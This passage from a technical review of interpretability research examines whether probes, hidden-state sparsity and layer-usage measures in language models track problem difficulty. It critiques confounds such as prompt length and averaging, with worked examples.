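| Real labels | 0.84 | 0.80 |
| One random label per position | 0.62 | 0.60 |
| Real labels shuffled within each position | 0.55 | 0.53 |

The first control shows that the probes can partly detect position, and the second shows that this helps them little, so position explains only a small part of the result. But neither control rules out an effect of question difficulty. At any position, states from easier questions may succeed more often, and both controls destroy that relation. The probe could therefore have learned which questions are easy rather than which states are useful. Computing the AUC among states from the same response would test this.

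### Comparing attempts at the same problem

Researchers often train probes to predict from early hidden states whether a response will end in a correct answer. Such a probe might detect that the attempt is going well, or only that the problem is easy. Bulut (2026), in *It's the Problem, Not the Path*, separates these two possibilities by comparing attempts at the same problem. The question's length, topic and difficulty are then identical, so they cannot explain a difference between successful and failed attempts.

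An AUC compares pairs of responses, one correct and one incorrect. Some pairs come from the same problem and some from different problems, so the usual pooled AUC is a weighted average:

$$\mathrm{AUC}_{\text{pooled}} = \lambda\,\mathrm{AUC}_{\text{within}} + (1-\lambda)\,\mathrm{AUC}_{\text{between}}$$

Here $\lambda$ is the share of pairs from the same problem. A predictor that uses only the question gives every attempt at a problem the same score, so its within-problem AUC is exactly 0.5, but its pooled AUC can still be high. Suppose a model solves one problem in nine of ten attempts and another in one of ten. The ten correct and ten incorrect attempts form 100 pairs, of which 18 come from the same problem. A predictor that ranks the first problem as easier gets 81 of the other 82 pairs right, and its pooled AUC is 0.90. When a study has only one response per problem, as many do, $\lambda$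 is zero and the AUC provides no direct evidence about individual attempts.

Bulut first measured how well difficulty alone predicts whether an attempt succeeds. On 192,315 public responses from DeepSeek-R1, the success rate of the other attempts at the same problem predicted an attempt's outcome with an AUC of 0.873, even though 92% of the problems had only one other attempt. On a set of graduate-level science questions, with 256 attempts each by Llama-3.3-70B, the AUC was 0.917. Published probes of hidden states score between 0.79 and 0.95. Difficulty alone could therefore produce scores in this range, though this doesn't prove that the probes rely on it.

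A more direct test used 128 MATH problems that a 7-billion-parameter model distilled from DeepSeek-R1 had attempted 256 times each. Bulut fed the responses back through the model and trained a probe much like the one in *Temporal Predictors of Outcome in Reasoning Language Models*. The within-problem figures come from the 22 problems that had enough of both correct and incorrect attempts. These problems account for 94% of all failures.

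| Tokens written | Pooled AUC | Within-problem AUC | Within-problem AUC, probe trained on centred states |
|---|---|---|---|
| 4 | 0.849 | 0.496 | 0.490 |
| 8 | 0.678 | 0.481 | 0.526 |
| 16 | 0.586 | 0.495 | 0.486 |
| 32 | 0.561 | 0.525 | 0.556 |
| 128 | 0.548 | 0.515 | 0.524 |
| 512 | 0.547 | 0.497 | 0.521 |

After four tokens, Bulut's pooled AUC almost equals the 0.84 that *Temporal Predictors* reports, but it falls quickly as the response goes on. Within problems, the same probe did no better than chance at any of the ten points tested. Bulut attributes this pattern to information about the prompt that the first few hidden states still carry and that then fades. The two studies differ more after eight tokens, where *Temporal Predictors* reports an AUC above 0.80 and Bulut reports 0.678, with a wide interval from 0.50 to 0.84.

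A probe trained on all problems together might learn to recognise difficulty and miss a weaker signal about the attempt. Bulut therefore subtracted each problem's average hidden state and trained a new probe (last column). The new probe detected no signal after four tokens and a weak one later, with a highest AUC of 0.556.

Separate probes for each problem found a strong signal in three of the 22, with AUCs of 0.78 to 0.92 after four tokens. In two of the three, the failed responses were four to six times shorter than the successful ones, apparently because the model had answered without working through the problem. These three problems contain only 84 of the 2,178 failures, and because Bulut weighted problems by their number of failures, they contribute about 4% of the weight in the table's averages. Early internal signals therefore predict some rare kinds of failure, but not most failures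 on problems that the model often gets wrong.

Bulut also ran a preregistered test on two small models, Gemma-4 E4B and Ministral-3 3B. The baseline used the annotated difficulty level, topic, five simple text properties and model identity. Adding fifteen internal signals from the first 512 tokens raised the AUC for eventual success from 0.83 to 0.85. The 95% interval for the change, from −0.05 to 0.17, is too wide to rule out a useful gain. For a second outcome, whether the model could solve the problem within 4,096 tokens, the AUC fell from 0.88 to 0.78.

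The other half of the paper applies similar reasoning to supposed breakthroughs, points in a response after which the model suddenly tends to succeed. A model that continues from a later point has used more tokens, so Bulut compared each continuation with a fresh start given the same total number of tokens. The partial response met the criteria for a real breakthrough in only one of 178 combinations of problem and model.

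The within-problem evidence comes from one model of moderate size, one subject and the first 512 tokens. Bulut also ran the responses through a compressed version of the model, which may have obscured weak signals. Probes placed later, such as just after the model writes an intermediate answer, may detect more about the attempt. The results do not count against using probes to decide which problems need more computation, because probes used that way should detect difficulty.

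This method holds difficulty fixed, so it can't show how internal measures change with difficulty. It also doesn't work for hidden states in the prompt, which are the same in every attempt. But it can estimate how much of a gap between easy and hard problems comes from wrong answers. Suppose a measure taken over the response averages 0.08 higher on hard problems, where 70% of responses are wrong, than on easy ones, where 10% are. If wrong responses average 0.02 higher than right ones to the same problem, the extra errors account for (0.7 − 0.1) × 0.02 = 0.012 of the gap. This estimate assumes that an error shifts the measure equally on easy and hard problems. Researchers can check that assumption using the problems at each level that have both right and wrong responses.

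## Are hidden states sparser on harder inputs?

In March 2026, Jin and colleagues reported that the last-layer hidden state at the prompt's final token is sparser on harder inputs. They found this with harder questions, longer lists of answer options, statements that conflict with known facts, and longer contexts. Each comparison also varies something besides difficulty, so the result is a good test case for the controls in the preceding sections.

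### Top-k energy and effective rank

Top-k energy is the share of a vector's squared magnitude that sits in its largest coordinates:

$$E_k(h) = \frac{\sum_{i \,\in\, \text{largest } k\%} h_i^2}{\sum_{i=1}^{d} h_i^2}$$

Effective rank uses all the coordinates. Each coordinate's share of the energy is $p_i = h_i^2 / \sum_j h_j^2$, and

$$\mathrm{EffRank}(h) = \frac{1}{d}\exp\Big(-\sum_{i=1}^{d} p_i \ln p_i\Big)$$

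A sparser vector has a higher Top-k energy and a lower effective rank. For the vector (6, 3, 2, 1), the squares are 36, 9, 4 and 1, which sum to 50. The top 25% of the four coordinates is just the largest one, so the Top-25% energy is 36/50 = 0.72. Each coordinate's share of the total energy is 0.72, 0.18, 0.08 and 0.02. The entropy of these shares is 0.83, so the effective rank is $e^{0.83}/4 \approx 0.57$. A vector with about 2.3 equally large coordinates out of four, and the rest zero, would have the same effective rank. For (5, 5, 5, 5), the Top-25% energy is 0.25 and the effective rank is 1.

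Doubling every number in a vector changes neither measure, but it doubles the mean absolute value. Jin and colleagues also report this value and treat a low one as a sign of sparsity. That interpretation is safe only if the hidden states being compared have similar norms.

For comparison, a long vector of independent, normally distributed random numbers has a Top-5% energy of about 28%, a Top-10% energy of about 44% and an effective rank of about 0.48.

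### What changed along with difficulty

| Source of difficulty | Models | Held fixed | What else changed, or may have |
|---|---|---|---|
| MATH-500, levels 1 to 5 | Qwen2.5-7B | Instructions, answer format | Topic, source contest, prompt length |
| 10,000 DeepMath problems | Qwen2.5-1.5B and 3B | Instructions | Topic, source, prompt length |
| 10, 15 or 20 answer options | Qwen2.5-3B and four others | Question, correct answer | Prompt length, number of permitted letters |
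| Statements that conflict with facts | Three models of 32 to about 70 billion parameters | Nearly all the wording | Correct reply, naturalness of the sentence |
| Contexts of 8K to 64K tokens | Llama-3.2-1B and Qwen2.5-7B | Question, answer options | Prompt length, share of relevant text |

The test that adds answer options controls subject matter best, because it compares each question with itself. Jin and colleagues started from MMLU-Pro, which has ten options per question, and added five or ten wrong ones by altering existing options, for example by flipping a sign. Sparsity rose with the number of options in nearly every academic field. But a longer list adds tokens and increases the number of letters the model can reply with, which doubles when ten options are added. A model that gives every letter equal probability has a next-token entropy of 2.3 nats with ten letters and 3.0 with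 twenty. In the printed example, the five added options carry the letters H, I, J, K and M, although H, I and J already label other answers. If the test prompts had the same fault, the longer lists were also malformed. A cleaner test would keep ten options and make the wrong ones more plausible.

The conflicting statements match the originals closely in length. In one, an equation shows the equality of "9 expressions" instead of "two expressions". The model must judge whether the sentence is correct and reply only with "True" or "False". The expected reply therefore probably differs between conditions, and the model produces it from the last hidden state. States that precede "False" may simply be sparser than states that precede "True". Asking whether the sentence is *wrong* would swap the two replies and reveal such an effect. Rejecting a false definition is also not obviously harder than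 accepting a true one.

The long-context test makes questions harder by lengthening the prompt. When Jin and colleagues put more background text around the same question, the last layers became sparser while the middle layers hardly changed. Longer prompts also spread attention over more tokens and move the question to a later position. Position alone can affect some kinds of sparsity. In *Sparser, Faster, Lighter Transformer Language Models* (2026), far more activations were non-zero at the first few tokens of a text than at later ones, although that study counted zeros in specially trained models. One way to separate length from difficulty is to keep only questions that the model answers equally reliably at context lengths of 8K and 64K. If the hidden states still become sparser on those questions, failure on the task can't be the reason.

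### Five averages or thousands of problems

For MATH-500, Jin and colleagues report that accuracy has a correlation of −0.915 with Top-10% energy and 0.897 with the mean absolute value. They calculated both from averages for the five difficulty levels. For single DeepMath problems, the correlation between the difficulty score and Top-10% energy was only 0.13 in the 3B model and 0.27 in the 1.5B model.

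The two sets of figures are compatible, because averaging removes most of the variation between problems. If each level has $n$ problems and the level averages lie roughly on a straight line, a single-item correlation of $r$ becomes a correlation between averages of about

$$R \approx \frac{r\sqrt{n}}{\sqrt{1+(n-1)r^2}}$$

MATH-500 has 100 problems per level on average. At that size, a correlation of 0.20 across individual problems is enough to produce a correlation of 0.90 across level averages. With 1,000 problems per level, a correlation of 0.13 across problems would produce 0.97 across averages. A high correlation across averages therefore shows a steady trend, but doesn't show that the trend is large.

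It also doesn't show what causes the trend. Accuracy falls from level to level, so anything else that changes steadily across the levels, possibly including prompt length, will correlate strongly with accuracy. With only five points, the 95% interval around the correlation of −0.915 is wide, running from about −0.99 to −0.17.

The single-item correlations measure the strength of the relation better. Difficulty accounts for 1.7% of the variance in Top-10% energy in the 3B model and 7.3% in the 1.5B model. Assuming roughly normal distributions, the harder of two randomly chosen DeepMath problems has the sparser hidden state about 54% of the time in the 3B model and 59% in the 1.5B model.

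Confounding could easily explain correlations this small. A confounder that correlates at 0.36 with both difficulty and sparsity would produce all of the 0.13 correlation, and one that correlates at 0.52 with both would produce the 0.27. Prompt length and topic are obvious candidates. Even the much stronger correlations of the difficulty probes on DeepMath, discussed earlier, shrank by half or more after controls for length, topic and entropy.

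Hidden states contain more information about difficulty than sparsity captures. Lugoloobi and Russell's best probe tracked difficulty far more closely than sparsity did, though on different problems with different labels. *Geometric Signatures of Reasoning* (2026) used the hidden states along a whole response and counted the dimensions needed to capture 90%, 95% or 99% of their variation. This count separated level 1 from level 5 of MATH-500 with an AUC of 0.90 in a 0.5-billion-parameter model and 0.96 in a 7-billion-parameter model. The comparison leaves out the three middle levels, which makes separation easier. It also doesn't replicate Jin and colleagues' work, because it measures the spread of many states along a response rather than the concentration of energy within one state. Response length can also drive such a count, as it did in Gjølbye and colleagues' programming results.

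Jin and colleagues also used the sparsity of individual problems to choose worked examples for a prompt, picking those that resemble the new problem in both meaning and Top-k energy. Qwen2.5-7B solved 76.6% of MATH-500 with this method and 75.2% with Auto-CoT, an existing method. The difference is seven problems out of 500, which could easily be chance. Comparing the method with one that picks examples by meaning alone would show whether sparsity contributes anything.

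### The effect of one random word

In another experiment, Jin and colleagues asked Qwen2.5-1.5B to complete "What color are mangoes on the inside? They are" after four kinds of context.

| Context | Example | Top-5% energy |
|---|---|---|
| Related | On the inside, bananas are white. | 57.2% |
| Irrelevant | The capital of Canada is Ottawa. | 58.2% |
| Counterfactual | On the inside, bananas are green. | 59.8% |
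| Random | Promotion | 76.0% |

The random word produced by far the sparsest states, even though its prompt was the shortest, so length can't explain this result as it might explain the long-context one. Difficulty isn't a convincing explanation either, since a stray word hardly makes the question harder than a false statement about bananas does. Jin and colleagues argue that nonsense is furthest from the model's training text and so fails to activate the model's broad semantic features.

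Unlike the other conditions, the random condition also has no complete sentence before the question, and the question starts within the first few tokens of the prompt. Adding one condition with no context and another with a context of six random words would help to separate the effects of these two differences.

The effective ranks reported for this experiment don't fit the formula. In the related condition, the top 10% of coordinates hold an average of 67% of the energy, so the average effective rank has to be below 0.5, but the reported value is 0.67. The Top-k figures are therefore safer to use here.

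### Why only the last layer?

At layer 8 of the 1.5B model, the correlation between difficulty and Top-10% energy was −0.09, compared with 0.27 at the last layer, and effective rank rose slightly with difficulty instead of falling. Jin and colleagues conclude that intermediate layers are unreliable for tracking difficulty and that the effect emerges only near the output. They cite this comparison as their reason for using the last layer, so the correlations they report there may be slightly inflated. The long-context test gave a similar result with different models and data.

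The model converts the last layer's hidden state directly into the next-token distribution. In the mathematics tests, the prompt asks for the final answer at the end of the response, so at the last prompt token the model is usually about to write the first word of a solution. A difference in the last layer's sparsity at that token could reflect how predictable that word is.

Macocco, Graichen and colleagues (2025), in *Outlier dimensions favor frequent tokens in language models*, describe a mechanism that could connect sparsity to next-token predictions. They ran 50,000 Wikipedia passages through eight models and looked for outlier coordinates, which are last-layer coordinates with extreme values on at least half of the inputs. Qwen2.5-14B has 38 of these out of 5,120 coordinates. Setting those 38 to zero lowered its next-token accuracy from 49.9% to 32.2%. With only those 38 left, the model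 mostly predicted very common tokens such as a space, "the" or a comma. In five of the eight models, the outlier coordinates act as a constant bias towards frequent tokens, which the other coordinates have to outweigh when a different token fits better.

Top-k energy may therefore mostly measure the balance between this constant push and everything else. Suppose the outlier coordinates have an energy of 50 on every prompt, while the other coordinates have 50 on easy prompts and 40 on hard ones, where the model has a less definite prediction. The outliers' share rises from 50% to 56% although their energy has not changed. The mean absolute value also falls, which matches the results of Jin and colleagues. This would also explain the weak results at layer 8, since Macocco and colleagues found that most of the last layer's outliers are not outliers in earlier layers.

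This explanation has not been tested on the difficulty results, and the Qwen models in the mathematics tests, with 1.5 to 7 billion parameters, are smaller than the model Macocco and colleagues studied. A simple test is to identify the outlier coordinates on unrelated text, remove them and recompute the sparsity of the rest. If sparsity no longer varies with difficulty, the relation came from the balance between the outliers and the other coordinates.

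### A toy model with one short format

Jin and colleagues also trained small transformers from scratch on invented facts. Each input is a line such as "Q12 P5 Q7", where relation P5 links entity Q12 to entity Q7, and the model has to predict the last entity. Some facts follow from others by rules that chain several relations. Every line has the same format and nearly the same length, so this is their best-controlled experiment.

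The easy items are facts from the training data. The medium and hard items are not in it, but the model could deduce them using rules of at least three steps (medium) or one or two steps (hard). The table shows Top-5% energy after 2,000 training steps for the model with 0.04 billion parameters and after 2,500 for the others.

| Parameters | Easy | Medium | Hard |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.02 billion | 26.11% | 26.03% | 26.26% |
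| 0.04 billion | 25.96% | 25.94% | 26.06% |
| 0.17 billion | 27.64% | 27.58% | 27.76% |
| 1.34 billion | 29.60% | 29.75% | 30.11% |

Only in the largest model does sparsity increase steadily from easy to medium to hard items. Its accuracy fell from 81% to 63% to 38% across the three sets, while its Top-5% energy rose by half a percentage point between easy and hard. The order was the same at two earlier checkpoints, but the value for the easy items fell from 30.28% to 29.60% between steps 1,500 and 2,500, which is more than the gap between easy and hard. In the smaller models, hidden states are also slightly sparser on hard items than on easy ones, but they are least sparse on medium items. Repeating the training with different random starting weights would show whether gaps this small are reliable.

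Items with shorter rules are harder here because short rules apply to many entities, so several answers often fit the same question. The hard set is therefore more ambiguous, but it doesn't require more reasoning. Most of the increase in the largest model, 0.36 of 0.51 percentage points, occurs between the medium and hard sets, neither of which the model had seen. The step from memorised to unseen facts accounts for only 0.15 percentage points. Uncertainty between several valid answers fits this pattern better than lack of exposure does.

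Sparsity rose and then fell during training. On a fixed set of training items, Top-5% energy rose from 27.5% to about 31.8% in the first 1,300 steps, while accuracy climbed above 60%. Top-5% energy then fell to 27.8% by step 5,000. Jin and colleagues interpret the rise as the model selecting useful features and the fall as it spreading information over more features. But Top-5% energy in both the untrained and the fully trained model is close to the 28% expected from random numbers, so a dense hidden state isn't by itself evidence of a rich representation.

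They support this account with a proof that, in a simplified model, weight decay (a training penalty that shrinks a model's weights) causes the early rise in sparsity. But they trained the toy models without weight decay, so the proof can't explain the rise they observed. The proof also concerns the mean absolute value, which depends on the vector's length.

Top-5% energy is also much lower in the toy models than in real ones. Qwen2.5-1.5B had a Top-5% energy of at least 57% in the mango experiment, about twice the value for random numbers, while the toy models barely exceed the random value. Whatever concentrates the energy in real models seems to be mostly missing from the toy ones.

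### Familiarity or difficulty

Jin and colleagues attribute their results to familiarity. They propose that a model learns broad sets of features for patterns it has seen often, and that an unfamiliar input activates only a narrow part of them. This explains the result for the random word, which difficulty does not, and it fits the results for the false definitions and the unusually long lists of options. In *On the Predictive Power of Representation Dispersion in Language Models*, Li, Li and colleagues (2026) found that models predict text better when their hidden states for different contexts point in more varied directions. But large outlier coordinates shared by all contexts would make the directions more alike, so this finding doesn't favour familiarity over the explanation based on outliers.

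Suresh, Stanley and colleagues (2026), in *At the Edge of Understanding*, used a sparse autoencoder, a network that rewrites each hidden state as a combination of features from a large learned dictionary. In a small model trained on simple stories without spelling mistakes, putting a typo in every word activated nearly 30% more distinct features at layer 6 of 8. This result and Jin and colleagues' finding that hidden states are sparser on harder inputs can both be true. Suresh, Stanley and colleagues counted features over a whole text in a middle layer, whereas Jin and colleagues measured coordinates of one hidden state in the last layer. A vector with most of its energy in a few coordinates may still need many dictionary features to describe it.

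Familiarity and difficulty often go together, but a question full of typos can be easy, and a long multiplication in standard notation can be hard. If unfamiliarity causes the sparsity, harder benchmark questions have sparser states only because they tend to be less familiar. No independent group appears to have replicated the finding, with or without controls for length.

An experiment that varies familiarity and difficulty separately could settle the question. For example, every prompt could ask whether a product exceeds a given number. Asking whether 347 × 286 exceeds 20,000 is easy, while asking whether it exceeds 99,000 is hard, because the product is 99,242. The numbers to multiply, the wording and the number of digits stay the same. For an unfamiliar version, the researcher would replace the multiplication sign with a rare symbol of the same token length. The instructions in every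 prompt, familiar or not, would define that symbol. "Yes" should be correct equally often in all four sets of prompts. Suresh and colleagues used a similar control. They chose typos that kept the length of the text and gave their model one token per character, so a typo couldn't split a word into more tokens.

If Top-k energy differs between the two notations but not between easy and hard questions, familiarity is the better explanation. If it differs between easy and hard questions in both notations, difficulty has its own effect, although it may act through the model's uncertainty about the answer. The researcher should therefore also record next-token entropy. The analysis should also be repeated without the outlier coordinates. If the effect is as weak as the correlation of 0.13 in the 3B model, an 80% chance of detecting it requires about 230 easy and 230 hard questions in each notation.

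## Do models use more layers on harder problems?

Csordás, Manning and Potts found no sign in 2025 that models use more layers on harder problems. A second study had the same result, but Curth and colleagues later found limited evidence that some models do. These results may not conflict, because the three studies used different tasks, answer texts and measures. A harder problem might need more layers if it takes several steps that the model has to finish before it writes the next token, because a transformer layer can only build on what earlier layers have computed.

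### Skipping a layer

Csordás and colleagues estimate a layer's importance by leaving it out. They run a text through the model and record what each layer adds to the residual stream. They then run it again, passing the hidden states around layer $s$ unchanged, and compare what each later layer $\ell$ adds:

$$\text{change}_{s \to \ell} = \frac{\lVert c_\ell - \bar c_\ell \rVert}{\lVert c_\ell \rVert}$$

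Here $c_\ell$ is the normal contribution of layer $\ell$, and $\bar c_\ell$ is its contribution when the model skips layer $s$. The experiment also measures how much the next-token probabilities change.

In a second version of the experiment, Csordás and colleagues skip a layer only up to a chosen position in the text and measure the effects only after it, which isolates what the layer passes on to later tokens. In Llama 3.1 70B, on ten GSM8K problems, skipping a layer in the second half of the stack had almost no effect on later tokens, except for a few layers near the top. Skipping the same layers did affect the token the model was predicting at the time. They conclude that the second half mostly refines the current prediction.

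The depth score summarises the second version in one number. If $e_\ell$ is the importance of layer $\ell$ for later tokens, the score is

$$d = \frac{\sum_\ell \ell\, e_\ell}{\sum_\ell e_\ell}$$

For four layers with importances 4, 3, 2 and 1, the score is (4 + 6 + 6 + 4)/10 = 2.0. It rises when later layers account for more of the total importance.

The score can clearly differ between models. In *Do Depth-Grown Models Overcome the Curse of Depth?*, Kapl, Angelis and colleagues (2025) trained some 1.7-billion-parameter models with all 24 layers from the start and others that began with four layers and gained four more at a time in the middle of the stack. The grown models had higher depth scores, especially on mathematics. On a task that asks for the value of a variable, the ordinary model reached its final accuracy by layer 18, while the grown models kept improving up to the last layer.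 A flat score across difficulty levels is therefore not just a sign that the score never changes, but the score may still miss differences between tasks that are smaller than the difference between these two kinds of model.

### Flat scores on MATH and MQuAKE

Csordás and colleagues computed the depth score for the five difficulty levels of MATH and for questions from MQuAKE, which require combining a known number of facts. They used 20 random examples for each level or number of facts. The score did not increase with the difficulty level or the number of facts in two Llama 3.1 models and three Qwen 3 models. The conference version of the paper extends the wider analysis to the OLMo 2 models.

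The paper describes no control for the length of the question or the answer. Longer answers tend to raise the importance values, because each value is a maximum over later positions. If a longer answer multiplies every layer's importance by the same factor, the score doesn't change. If it adds the same amount to every layer, the score moves towards the middle of the stack. In the example above, adding 1 to each importance raises the score from 2.0 to 30/14 ≈ 2.14. So length could raise or lower the score, depending on which layers matter most.

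The paper also doesn't say whether the answers came from the datasets or from the model. Curth and colleagues describe them as generated. If the model did generate them, its answers to harder problems were probably wrong more often. If they came from the datasets, they were correct, but the model may have given them low probability, which would have the effects described earlier for supplied answers.

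A written solution divides a hard problem into small steps, and the model can read each result before it works out the next one. Csordás and colleagues similarly describe written reasoning as a way around the limits of a fixed number of layers. If the MATH answers included working, a level 5 solution might contain more steps than a level 1 solution without any single token being harder to predict. A depth score that stayed flat across levels would then be weak evidence about problems that the model has to solve without working.

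MQuAKE's short answers cause a different problem. Csordás and colleagues split earlier from later tokens at positions within the answer. The hidden state that predicts the first answer token belongs to the last token of the question, so it always comes before the split, and the score leaves out any effect on it. But the model has to combine the facts to predict that first token. Later answer tokens are easier to predict, as Gupta and colleagues found with facts from the same dataset.

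Another experiment by Csordás and colleagues avoids this problem. They replaced the hidden state of one token at one layer with an average state and recorded the largest change in the prediction of any answer token. If a model worked through a sum step by step across its layers, the numbers for later steps should stay important until later layers. In the Llama models, all the numbers stopped mattering at about the same point, around the middle of the stack. The Qwen models used more layers, but no more for later steps than for earlier ones. This is better evidence against step-by-step processing than the MQuAKE scores, although it comes from a few individual prompts, and the result for a question combining two facts was less clear.

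The samples are also too small for the flat scores to rule out weaker effects. With 20 problems per level, a comparison of levels 1 and 5 has an 80% chance of detecting a difference only if the difference is at least 0.9 standard deviations. A trend across all 100 problems would need a correlation of about 0.28 for the same chance of detection. The correlations between sparsity and difficulty across individual DeepMath problems were weaker than that.

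### Three datasets and three thresholds

Hu, Zhou and Zhang (2025), in *What Affects the Effective Depth of Large Language Models?*, compared HellaSwag, GSM8K and AIME24 in twelve models based on Qwen2.5, with 1.5 to 32 billion parameters. They define "effective depth" as the layer at which a model switches from computing new features to refining its prediction, and locate it in three ways:

- The first measure uses the cosine similarity between a layer's contribution and the residual stream. A negative value suggests that the layer is erasing information, and a positive one that it is strengthening what is already there. Effective depth is the layer where the average changes from negative to positive.
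- The second uses the logit lens and the Kullback–Leibler (KL) divergence, which measures how far one probability distribution is from another. Effective depth is the layer where the divergence from the final prediction drops below half its maximum.
- The third is the layer where the logit lens's five most likely tokens first overlap with the final five by more than 0.3.

The table averages their results over the twelve models, as a share of the total number of layers.

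| Measure | HellaSwag | GSM8K | AIME24 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Cosine similarity turns positive | 0.62 | 0.66 | 0.66 |
| KL divergence below half its maximum | 0.86 | 0.80 | 0.89 |
| Top-five overlap above 0.3 | 0.93 | 0.92 | 0.92 |

Hu and colleagues conclude that models don't use noticeably more layers for harder tasks. The averages mostly support this, but the cosine measure shows a small, consistent difference between HellaSwag and AIME24. Effective depth was one to four layers greater on AIME24 in seven models, equal in five, and lower in none. Compared with GSM8K, effective depth on AIME24 was higher in three models, lower in four and equal in five. Effective depth therefore increased with the change from everyday language to mathematics, but not consistently with the much larger increase in difficulty from school arithmetic to contest problems, which makes subject or format a more likely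 explanation than difficulty.

The low figure of 0.80 is due to one model, the smallest distilled version of DeepSeek-R1. Its effective depth by the KL measure was layer 1 on GSM8K, compared with layer 20 on HellaSwag and layer 24 on AIME24. Without that model, the three averages are 0.87, 0.87 and 0.89. A threshold can produce such jumps because a brief dip in the curve at an early layer can cross it. Hu and colleagues acknowledge that their measures are somewhat unstable, especially the two based on the logit lens. They don't report how many examples they used, where the answer text came from, or any control for length.

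### How confounding can hide an effect

A confounder can cancel a real difference between easy and hard tasks as well as create a false one. In the simplest case, the observed gap between hard and easy tasks is

$$\text{gap} = \tau + \beta\delta$$

where $\tau$ is the effect of difficulty, $\delta$ is how much more of the confounder the hard tasks have, and $\beta$ is how much each unit of the confounder changes the measure. The gap is zero whenever $\beta\delta = -\tau$.

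Averaging over response tokens could easily produce such a cancellation. Suppose connecting words become predictable at layer 6 in every response, while content words become predictable at layer 20 in responses to easy problems and layer 22 in responses to hard ones. If every response were half connecting words, the averages would be 13 for easy problems and 14 for hard ones. But if connecting words made up 56% of the responses to hard problems and still half of the responses to easy ones, both averages would be about 13, and the averages would no longer show the two-layer delay in content words.

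Real data can behave this way too, as when correcting for response length reversed the programming result of Gjølbye and colleagues.

The models all answered the same questions, with the same differences in subject and format, so the bias could point in the same direction in every model and hide the gap in many of them at once. This would be an unlikely coincidence if each model had its own confounders. The bias doesn't have to cancel the gap exactly, only reduce it below what the study can detect.

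Averaging can also hide an effect even when there is no confounder. If difficulty delays the prediction by four layers, but only for 5% of the tokens in a response, the average shifts by 0.2 layers. Measures that give the layer as a whole number, like those of Hu and colleagues, would usually miss this shift.

### Family stories with two to ten steps

Curth and colleagues tried to avoid these problems with a narrower task. They used the program CLUTRR to generate their family stories, with 100 stories for each chain length from two to ten relationships, and kept the subject, wording and answer format the same. They tested 29 models, from a GPT-2 with 117 million parameters to Phi-4 with 14 billion, and applied the logit lens to the last token of each story.

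In most of the smaller models, accuracy began to rise at the same layer for every chain length. In Phi-4-Reasoning, Qwen2-7B, Qwen2.5-7B and Llama-3.1-8B, it began to rise several layers earlier for short chains than for long ones. Curth and colleagues call this limited evidence that models adapt their use of layers.

Part of the delay could come from the lower accuracy on long chains. Suppose final accuracy is 80% on short chains and 20% on long ones, and a quarter of the correct answers in each group are readable by layer 20. Accuracy at that layer is then 20% for short chains and 5% for long ones, so the curve for long chains appears to start later even though the timing is identical. Dividing each curve by its highest value would remove this effect.

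The total probability of all kinship words also rose later for long chains in the larger models. This delay is harder to explain by the number of reasoning steps, because every story ends with the same kind of phrase, so the model can predict that a kinship word comes next without working out any relationship. The delay may come from uncertainty about which word is right or from the longer text.

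Curth and colleagues state that difficulty comes only from the length of the chain, because the stories contain no distracting facts. But each step also adds a sentence to the prompt, and they describe no control for this. Even if the extra text counts as part of the difficulty, the result can't show that the model uses the extra layers for reasoning.

CLUTRR can also generate stories with distracting facts, so a researcher could test this by comparing ordinary two-step stories with two-step stories that contain eight irrelevant sentences. If accuracy rises as late in the padded stories as in the ten-step ones, the number of steps isn't needed to explain the delay.

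### Following a relationship through the layers

The logit lens shows when an answer becomes readable, but not when the model moves the necessary information to the last token. Curth and colleagues studied this with causal patching:

1. They take a story and change one relationship, for example from "brother" to "father", so that the model's prediction changes.
2. They run both versions and store all the hidden states.
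3. They run the altered story again, but replace one token's hidden state at one layer with the state from the original story.
4. They measure how far the prediction returns to the original one.

The measure uses the difference between the logits of the original and the new answer. If this difference is $D_o$ in the original story, $D_a$ in the altered story and $D_p$ after patching, the recovery score is

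$$R = \max\left(0,\ \frac{D_p - D_a}{D_o - D_a}\right)$$

For example, if $D_o = 4$, $D_a = -2$ and $D_p = 1$, the score is 3/6 = 0.5, so patching has restored half of the difference.

Patching the changed word at an early layer restores the prediction completely, because no other token has received the altered information yet. The effect weakens once that information has moved to later tokens. Patching the last token has no effect at early layers and restores the prediction once the information has arrived there. The information is in transit in the layers between these two changes.

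In longer stories, information generally left the changed word at an earlier layer and, on average, also began to arrive at the last token earlier. Curth and colleagues conclude that models use more layers to combine information when chains are longer. But if both events move earlier by the same amount, the number of layers between them doesn't change. For example, information might leave at layer 12 and arrive at layer 20 in a short story, but leave at layer 9 and arrive at layer 17 in a long one. In a second set of stories with more varied relationships, information still left earlier but did not arrive earlier. That would mean more layers between the two events, so this set supports their conclusion better.

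Text length could again contribute, because more tokens usually follow the changed word in a longer story, and each can pick up the altered information. Replacing one hidden state doesn't remove those copies, so the recovery score may fall earlier in longer stories just because they contain more copies. The sample is also small, with at most 30 stories per setting, since each story requires a separate run for every token, layer and changed relationship.

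### Stronger adaptation after training on the task

Curth and colleagues then trained GPT-2 and Pythia models on 1,000 stories, replacing the names with numbered labels so the models couldn't memorise who was related to whom. They compared full fine-tuning, which changes all of a model's weights, with LoRA, which leaves the original weights fixed and learns small additions to some of them, here the attention weights.

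After full fine-tuning, correct answers appeared at later layers for longer chains, most clearly in the larger models. After LoRA, they appeared at about the same depth for all chain lengths. The two fine-tuning methods differed less under causal patching. With both, longer chains made the models start combining information earlier and finish later, so more layers were involved.

The models fine-tuned with LoRA reached the answer at similar depths for long and short stories, so longer text doesn't automatically delay the answer. However, the largest of these models has 2.8 billion parameters, and the delay in models without fine-tuning appeared mainly at 7 billion or more, so this result doesn't rule out a length effect in those larger models.

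Full fine-tuning also destroyed the models' general language ability. For the largest GPT-2, it raised perplexity on Wikipedia text (lower means better prediction) from 14 to over 1,000, while LoRA left it almost unchanged. The fully fine-tuned models also lost accuracy on chains of 11 to 15 steps, while the LoRA models did not. So a transformer can learn to spread steps over its layers, but the fully fine-tuned models are not evidence that an ordinary language model does.

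Csordás and colleagues found that training plays a similar role, although their results for existing models were negative. When they trained small transformers from scratch on arithmetic, the models used later layers for later steps of a calculation. The effect was stronger in a design that reuses the same layers several times, and when training didn't require the model to predict the question. They judged this by inspecting four examples, and acknowledge that an automatic measure is needed.

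Fine-tuning an existing model changed much less. After 10,000 training steps on arithmetic, Llama 3.2 3B appeared to rely more on its later layers, but in individual examples the change affected only the last one or two tokens before the answer. Training only on the answers made no difference, although Curth and colleagues did the same and found clear adaptation. The experiments differ in model, task and measure, and it isn't clear which difference explains the disagreement.

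### What could explain the disagreement

| | Csordás and colleagues | Hu and colleagues | Curth and colleagues |
|---|---|---|---|
| Difficulty label | MATH level; number of facts to combine | Choice of dataset | Number of relationships, 2 to 10 |
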